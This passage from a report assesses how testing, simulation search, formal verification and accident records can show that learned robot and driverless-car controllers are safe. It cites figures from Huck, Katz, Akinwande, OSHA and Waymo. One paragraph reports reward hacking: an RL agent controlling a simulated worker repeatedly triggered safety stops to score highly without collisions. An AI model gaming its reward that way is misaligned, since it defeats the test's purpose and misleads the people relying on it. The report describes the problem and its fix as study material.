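The results so far favour keeping some separate modules alongside learned policies. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026) added completion checking and replanning to existing policies without retraining them. The rate of complete success rose from 14.0% to 30.5% on trips from indoors to outdoors, and from 12.5% to 32.5% in the other direction. COMPASS alone never reached a distant goal hidden behind obstacles in simulation, but with a conventional global planner it reached such goals in every real run.

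These comparisons may undervalue end-to-end learning, since Idealworks has spent years refining its software on the robot used in the test. Abi Hana and colleagues think the case for learned navigation is clearest for new types of robot, which have no tuned software. They propose combining the existing global planner and safety scanner with a learned policy that also outputs the obstacles it detects. This output would help engineers only if it matched the obstacles that affect the policy's commands. Engineers could test this by removing a detected obstacle from the scene and checking whether the command changes.

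## What testing, verification and accident records can show

Before a company lets a learned controller drive robots among its staff, it needs evidence that serious failures are rare enough. The most direct way to get that evidence is to run the robots and count the failures, but this takes a very long time when failures are rare.

### How many hours a small risk requires

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is:

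*P* = e^(−*λT*)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *λ*, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 5%, which means *T* = 3.0/*λ*. For a limit of one failure per million hours, the upper end of PL d, they need about three million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots running 20 hours a day takes 150 days to accumulate them. Any failure along the way lengthens the test:

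| Dangerous failures during the test | Hours needed | Days for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 150 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 237 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 315 |

The stricter end of PL d, one failure per ten million hours, would take more than four years without a failure.

A software update may restart the count, because retraining a network can change its output for any image. If the company installs new weights every month, each version runs for only 600,000 hours. Even a month with no failures shows only that the rate is below five per million hours. The company can carry over some evidence from earlier versions if it can show that an update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, but this is hard for a network that nobody can fully analyse.

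Hours without hazards also provide little evidence of how a robot handles dangerous moments. If a worker steps out from behind a rack in front of a robot once every 1,000 hours, a test of three million hours includes about 3,000 such encounters. If all of them end well, the test shows that the robot fails in fewer than about one in 1,000. At a busier site, where workers step out every hour, a robot with that failure rate would have a dangerous failure about every 1,000 hours. The same robot could therefore pass the test at the first site and exceed the limit by a factor of a thousand at the second.

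The perception bound that Dixit and colleagues calibrated allows a failure in up to 15% of new environments. If a robot enters one new environment per hour, that is up to 0.15 failures per hour, or 150,000 times the upper limit for PL d. The chance of completing an eight-hour shift without a failure could be as low as 27%. Even if the robot entered only one new environment in a working year of 5,000 hours, the bound would allow a failure rate 30 times the PL d limit.

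Their robot had no collisions in 100 simulated rooms, which was better than its bound. But by the same arithmetic as before, this result shows only that the collision rate is below about 3% per room. At one room per hour, that still leaves a 30,000-fold gap.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulated robots can drive for millions of hours without endangering anyone, but most of those hours are as uneventful as real ones. Testers can save time by searching for conditions that cause collisions.

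*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated safety test of a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. Ceiling cameras track the robot and the workers, and a predictive controller plans the robot's motion. As a backup, laser scanners stop the robot if something enters their fields. In the simulation, reinforcement learning controlled the worker, choosing a walking speed of up to 1.5 m/s and a turning rate at each simulation step.

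The learning software received a score for how dangerous each moment was. A collision scored 100 to 200 points, with faster collisions scoring higher. If the robot was moving without touching the worker, the score was e^(−*d*), where *d* is the distance between them, so it rose towards 1 as they came closer. All other moments scored zero. Huck and colleagues did not count collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, since these reveal no flaw in the robot.

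The simulated tests used three starting positions, with the worker crossing the robot's path, facing the robot or walking ahead of it. The robot had either no scanner field, a 1.25 m field or a 2 m field. Each search tried up to 20,000 walks, and the best version of the search caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons. In one collision, the worker reached the moving robot through a gap between its scanner fields. An engineer can fix such a gap before anyone builds the robot.

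The search was less successful at finding different kinds of collision, and a search that keeps producing the same kind may miss others. Huck and colleagues distinguished nine types, by criteria such as direction, speed and whether the scanner had already triggered. With a scanner fitted, no method found all nine types from any starting position. With the 2 m field and the robot overtaking the worker, random walking found seven types and the best learned search found only five.

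The first version of the reward added up the score over the whole walk. The simulated worker learned to repeatedly step in front of the robot, trigger a safety stop, and step back until the robot restarted. This earned a high total without any collision, which researchers call reward hacking. Huck and colleagues then rewarded only the most dangerous moment of each walk, which ended the behaviour and reduced the average computing time by between 19% and 61%.

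The simulated controller always received the worker's true position, so this search could expose bad planning or poor scanner coverage but not misdetections. To find those, testers would also have to vary what the cameras record, such as lighting or cartons in front of a worker's legs.

Newer search methods are designed partly to find varied failures. Quality-diversity search sorts failures by type and keeps the most severe example of each, so another collision of a known type adds little. Researchers have also begun to use several policies to select test cases that are hard but solvable. If at least one policy avoids the collision, the case is solvable. These cases don't depend on the weaknesses of one policy, so a company could rerun them after every software update.

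Searching for failures in simulation doesn't measure how often they would happen. To estimate that rate, testers can use importance sampling, which makes a rare event common in simulation and corrects for the change. Suppose a worker runs out from behind a rack on one approach in 10,000, and the testers make this happen on half of the simulated approaches. Each resulting collision counts as 1/5,000 of a collision. If 10,000 simulated approaches produce 50 such collisions, the estimated rate is one per million approaches. Ordinary simulation would need a million approaches, on average, to produce one collision.

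The estimate is only as accurate as the figure of one in 10,000. If workers run ten times as often during the Christmas rush, the real collision rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations would not correct the error.

The simulator may also be wrong. Abi Hana and colleagues' two site-trained policies, for example, did almost equally well in simulation but very differently on the real floor. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) cites some evidence, from Ward and colleagues' work on two-armed robots, that failures found in a learned simulator carry over to real machines. Testers can check a simulated failure by recreating it with a real robot and a dummy, but they have no similar check for failures that the simulator never produced.

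### Proving that a camera-based controller is safe

Formal verification covers every case in a mathematical model, including cases that no tester would think to try. With a camera-based controller, the cases are hard to describe, because an engineer can write down a range of positions and speeds but not the set of all images that look like a warehouse aisle.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way around this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A camera on the wing supplies an image, and a network estimates the distance *p* from the centre line and the heading error *θ*. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

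*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

Katz and colleagues trained a second network, called a generator, to produce the image that the camera might record in a given state. The proof then took four steps:

1. They joined the generator to the controller. The combined network takes only four numbers, *p*, *θ* and two that vary the appearance of the runway, and its output determines the steering angle.
2. They divided the possible states into 16,384 cells.
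3. For each cell, verification software computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause.
4. From these ranges, they worked out every cell that the aircraft could enter next, erring on the side of including too many.

A cell *c* is then unsafe if any possible next cell *c*′ is unsafe:

*F*(*c*) = max *F*(*c*′)

*F* is 1 for cells off the runway. Any cell that still has *F* = 0 at the end is safe for every generated image. A value of 1 is inconclusive, because step 4 may include cells that the aircraft could never reach.

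The proof showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, provided its heading error is reasonably small. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft settles near the centre within 16 seconds. Simulated drives from nine starting positions had suggested the same, but they could not rule out failure from other positions.

The guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 flight-simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) describe how the earlier team simplified the task to make the proof feasible. The team reduced the controller's input from colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, and replaced the first generator with a smaller network. Some generated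 images had obvious defects, so the team narrowed the range of the two appearance numbers to exclude them.

Katz and colleagues checked the image generator by measuring how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. The best generator came close to most of them. This test can show whether the generator missed part of its training data, but not what the training data lacked. They left other weather and times of day to future work. Those omissions matter because rain was enough to send Sinha and colleagues' camera-steered aircraft off the runway.

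### From taxiing to emergency braking

Cai and colleagues then studied a harder problem, in which a car must brake for a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and a network estimates the distance from a camera image 20 times a second. Their method analyses several steps together rather than bounding each one separately, which stops small overestimates from accumulating. With grey images, it still left 38% of the starting states undecided.

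In September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues settled all of that grey-image problem. Their software first simulates many drives from each of 10,000 cells to look for crashes. If it finds none, it computes all the states that the car could reach. If the result is too imprecise, it works backwards from a crash to the states that could lead to it. This backward step completed the proof for more than half of the cells that the software proved safe.

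| Images and method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | Computing time on graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 hours |
| Grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 hours |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 hours so far |

The method found crashes in about 35% of cells, counting a whole cell as unsafe if one point in it is. Most of these cells reflect the limits of the brakes. With the benchmark's strongest braking, 7.9 m/s², about 32% of the starting states are already too close and too fast for any controller to stop in time.

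For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the earlier kind of generator with one whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. This lets an engineer state which range of conditions the proof covers, whereas the extra inputs in the earlier generators had no clear meaning. The new generator also reproduced unseen images more accurately, with less than 1% as many parameters. But it was trained on simulated images, and no proof connects its images to those of a real camera.

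Choosing a perception network because it makes safety easier to prove can mean accepting a less accurate one. For their main result, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the colour benchmark's original network with a simpler one. In a separate test with ten hours of computing, their software proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with the original. However, the simpler network's distance estimates were off by 38 cm on average, compared with 17 cm for the original.

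The warehouse crossing is much harder to verify than either problem. Even a simple description needs about five variables, such as the robot's distance and speed and the worker's position and speed. With 100 values for each, the verifier would have to check ten billion cells. If each took as long to compute as the average cell in the grey-image proof, the work would take about a billion hours. Better methods could reduce this greatly, but the generator would also have to produce images of workers in every posture, behind every arrangement of cartons.

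### Accidents in factories and warehouses

Accident records include causes that would not appear in a simulator or a proof. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) publishes short summaries of serious workplace injuries, several of which involve automated vehicles.

On 24 May 2019 a worker was putting labels on pallets beside an AGV. According to the OSHA summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, someone had changed the vehicle's software to treat the area as "free" instead of excluding it. The AGV put down a pallet of tiles there and pinned the worker against another pallet. A colleague tried to use the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The worker dislocated and fractured a hip.

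On 12 June 2021 a worker was working on an automated guided vehicle (AGV) when a second one approached and broke the worker's leg with its forks, according to the OSHA summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*. An OSHA injury report in RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview*, apparently about the same accident, adds that the first vehicle had stalled. The stall had brought the worker into the second vehicle's path.

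Other accident records show different causes. Washington State's FACE programme investigated a death in 2015 involving a laser-guided vehicle with raised forks. The victim was probably bending or kneeling under the forks, outside the area covered by the safety sensor, to remove a piece of plastic. When the obstacle was gone, the vehicle reset itself and the forks came down. An OSHA report republished by RecallCheck describes an accident in September 2021 in which a pole carried by an AGV struck a UPS worker in the chest. RecallCheck's *Amazon Fulfillment Center* records that in August 2024 a robotic drive unit fractured the ankle of a worker walking on the robotics floor of an Amazon site in Colorado.

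The summaries are too brief to settle what caused each accident, but they suggest which measures might have prevented it:

| Accident | Sensing that might have helped | Other measures that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, falling forks | A sensor covering the space under the forks | Restarting only after a person confirms that everyone is clear |
| 2019, pallet put down on a work area | A sensor covering the place where the load goes | Checking map changes with the people who work there, and a working emergency stop |
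| 2021, second vehicle | Detection of people ahead of the fork tips | Stopping traffic around a stalled vehicle |
| 2021, pole | A sensor covering the whole load | A limit on how far loads may stick out |
| 2024, drive unit | Unclear, because the report does not explain why the unit failed to stop | Stopping the robots near anyone on foot |

Better sensing might have prevented at least four of the five accidents, mostly by covering more space. A more accurate network using the same sensors might have changed little, since no network can recognise a person outside its sensors' field of view. NIST, the US standards institute, also mentions accidents in which automated guided vehicles' on-board sensors did not detect nearby workers.

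In the 2019 case, a controller that followed its map perfectly would still have injured the worker. Perception could have provided a second check, but only if the designers had let it override the map. The emergency stop also failed, and better perception would not have fixed that.

Five cases cannot show how common each cause is. None of the reports mentions a learned controller, and the older vehicles probably had none. The reports also omit near misses and the number of hours that similar vehicles ran without an accident, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from them. Even counting the accidents is difficult, because RecallCheck's three reports fall under three different event types, one of which explicitly excludes powered vehicles. A researcher who searched only for injuries from rolling powered vehicles would find the Amazon case and miss the other two.

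### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have a much better public record. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
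| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark for human drivers. These figures count crashes regardless of fault. The human figure for crashes causing any injury includes an estimate of those that drivers never reported to the police. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the districts where its cars drive, but not for the time of day.

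An independent study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and includes only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers for these crashes and 81% lower for those with injuries. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

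At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles represent about 18 million hours of driving. That is six times the three million hours needed to demonstrate a rate of one failure per million hours, although the total covers many software versions. The cars had one injury crash per 100,000 hours. They can therefore be much safer than human drivers and still have injury crashes at ten times the rate PL d permits for dangerous failures. The two rates measure different things, since other drivers cause some of the crashes and most dangerous failures of a safety function injure nobody, but the comparison shows roughly how strict the industrial limit is.

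### Construction zones

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the date as 5 November. On Highway 280, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

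Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the DMV noted that cars were still entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) mentions a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, followed by software changes. After the November order, Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the California halt as Waymo's second there in 2026.

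These incidents are consistent with the crash figures, which could hardly include them. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and a car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count. The software could therefore endanger a road crew many times before an injury appeared in the table.

Even injuries would barely change the average if they happened in a rare situation. Suppose that 0.1% of Waymo's miles were in construction zones and that its cars had ten times the human injury-crash rate there. Its overall rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo could still report 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although road workers would face far more danger than that figure suggests.

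Analysts have also pointed out that the cars are limited to roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A construction closure changes the road after it has been mapped. The public reports do not establish whether the cars failed to detect the closure or misinterpreted it, and the two faults would need different repairs.

To find such weaknesses, an operator has to count each kind of situation separately. If a new software version encounters 3,000 varied road closures without entering any, the operator can be 95% confident that it would enter fewer than about one in 1,000 similar closures. The operator can stage many of these closures on a test track instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. The result would not cover closures marked in ways the test designers had not thought to include.

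Outsiders can check Waymo's average crash rates only because the company publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS points out that US law requires operators of driverless cars to report crashes but not miles, and its researchers could not calculate crash rates for the other companies.
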